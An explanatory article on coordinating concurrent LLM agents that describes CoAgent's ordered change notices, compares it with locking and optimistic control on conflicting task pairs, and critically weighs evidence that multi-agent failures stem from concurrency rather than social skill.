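The system sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones. If it notified every agent of every change, the two agents that each halve the other's number would both read 8 and write 4, then each receive a notice and write 2, then 1, and so on without end, which is called livelock. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and gets no notices from the second. The second is notified that x is now 4, changes y to 2 and stops. Agents also wait only for those before them, so no loop of waiting agents can form. Numbering resources prevents deadlock for the same reason.

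In the canary example, A comes before B in the order. B has already read geo's version when A repairs it, so B receives a notice. B reads the version again, sees that only the canary's version is wrong, and corrects it. B finishes the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and the rest of its work remains valid. A doesn't need to know about the canary, because in this order A would have finished before the canary existed.

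### Ten tests with built-in conflicts

Lyu and colleagues compared CoAgent with the older methods on ten pairs of tasks, half involving office software and half involving a live cluster. They took the first task of each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the second to conflict with it. Two agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted each pair ten times under each method. The table also gives the times for the canary example, one of the ten pairs.

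| Method | Canary example | Canary correct | Average speed, ten pairs (one agent at a time = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | yes | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no | about 1.5 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | yes | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | yes | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | yes | 1.4 |

Without coordination, the agents finished quickly but got only 13% of the trials right. Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and restarting an agent after a deadlock used up most of the time saved by working in parallel. In the canary example, B was stuck for about 21 seconds and then repeated all its work. Optimistic control had 0.95 restarts per trial and used 1.83 times as many tokens as running one agent at a time. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many.

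Cursor's agents had to manage the lock themselves and often did it badly. In this test a program took and released the locks, so agents couldn't forget to release them. Even so, agents using locks were barely faster than agents working one at a time. Managing locks better would therefore have solved only part of Cursor's problem.

The 13% shouldn't be read as a typical success rate for uncoordinated agents, because Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict. They also tested only two agents at a time. In a larger team, the last agent in the order could receive notices from all the others, and the time spent on repairs might grow.

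CoAgent's guarantee of a serializable result rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it worked alone from a suitable starting state.
- Agents act only through tools that correctly declare what they read and change, and they deal with each notice before their next action.
- An agent that receives a notice judges correctly whether it matters and repairs every step that depended on the old value.

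The third assumption failed in five of the 100 trials, when an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it affected its task. Such a mistake can still leave a bad canary, but agents no longer have to notice the change by themselves. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to misjudge notices less often.

The second assumption rules out the ordinary command line, which agents use for almost everything, because a program can't tell in advance what an arbitrary command will read or change. CoAgent therefore includes a separate agent that can inspect the system but not change it, and builds new tools on request. This agent built 25 tools over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks. An agent using those tools completed 63 of the tasks, while an agent using the command line completed 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the tool list, which shows the agent what is worth checking. The experiment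 tested the tools but not how CoAgent handles conflicts.

Undoing a change also can't erase effects it has already had. CoAgent applies changes immediately, so a customer might see a misplaced one before the system corrects it.

### Concurrency or social skill?

Khatua and colleagues attributed the failures in CooperBench to causes such as broken commitments, which suggest that agents lack the social skills people use to work together. In an August 2026 position paper, Yang and colleagues argue that many such failures are really concurrency failures, which designers should handle with locks, version checks and similar mechanisms. They limit the claim to agents that share something they can all change. They also argue that better models will still need these mechanisms, because conflicts become almost certain as teams grow.

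The evidence Yang and colleagues cite is weaker than it first appears. The best of it is CAID's results on PaperBench, which were 63.3% when agents worked in separate copies, 55.5% when they shared a workspace and 57.2% for one agent. Models, tasks and the division into manager and engineers stayed the same, so the gap between the first two figures is good evidence that sharing a workspace did harm. But they leave out the results on Commit0-Lite, where the shared workspace did better than one agent.

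They also cite *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a system for fixing reported bugs whose success rate fell from 22% to 10% "after removing the task graph", which sets out which agent works when. But that test also removed the division into several agents, and it used only 50 bugs, so the number fixed fell from 11 to five. CodeR's agents also work one after another, so they can't interfere with one another by acting at the same time, and the result isn't evidence about concurrency.

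The claim that concurrency accounts for 67.1% of failures comes from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which gave each agent one part of a dataset and required the group to exchange messages or files to compute an answer from all of it. The 67.1% is the sum of two failure categories: agents that answered before they had heard from enough of the others (37.2%), and groups whose members gave different answers (29.9%). Both percentages are shares of all the runs examined, about half of which succeeded, and 67 runs are in both categories. If each run counts once, the two categories cover 135 of about 300 runs.

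The larger problem is how to classify these failures. The two categories may well account for more than 67.1% of failed runs, but no agent in Silo-Bench could change another agent's data. The agents also acted in rounds, and each could use everything the others had sent it in the previous round. One agent answered after hearing from 28 of 100 agents. A rule requiring agents to wait for all the others would have prevented this, which gives Yang and colleagues some support. But Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly failed at judging whether they had enough information and at combining it correctly. Three of the position paper's five authors also worked on Silo-Bench.

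Yang and colleagues also point out that the loss from coordination in Silo-Bench reached 100% "at high contention". The measure is

1 − (success rate of the group ÷ success rate of one agent with all the data).

No group of 50 or more agents succeeded on the hardest tasks, though a single agent sometimes did. Those tasks required a lot of communication, but the agents weren't competing for anything.

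In *MegaAgent* (2024), the system took 800 seconds to write a board game with its agents working in parallel, and 4,505 seconds without parallelism. Parallel work can therefore save time, but the paper notes that working without it does not hinder the system's performance. SagaLLM can undo steps in a plan, but Lyu and colleagues describe its plans as sequential, with no mechanism for keeping several agents' work serializable.

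Neither explanation covers all the cases. The CooperBench pairs had separate copies, as in CAID, and still did much worse than one agent. The agent that ignored what its partner had said it would add had current information, so a lock or a notice would not have helped. In the canary case, both agents did their jobs and neither knew of the other. A single message from A to B could have prevented the failure. CoAgent sends such a message automatically, so A doesn't have to remember to, but B still has to understand what the message means for its own work.

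Running the same agents on the same tasks one at a time is one way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Failures that disappear came from overlapping actions. In Lyu and colleagues' ten task pairs, almost all the failures that occurred without coordination disappeared when the agents took turns, but the researchers chose those pairs to conflict. Yang and colleagues call for benchmarks that vary how often agents need the same resources. Such benchmarks would show how common these failures are in ordinary work, which none of the studies they cite has measured.
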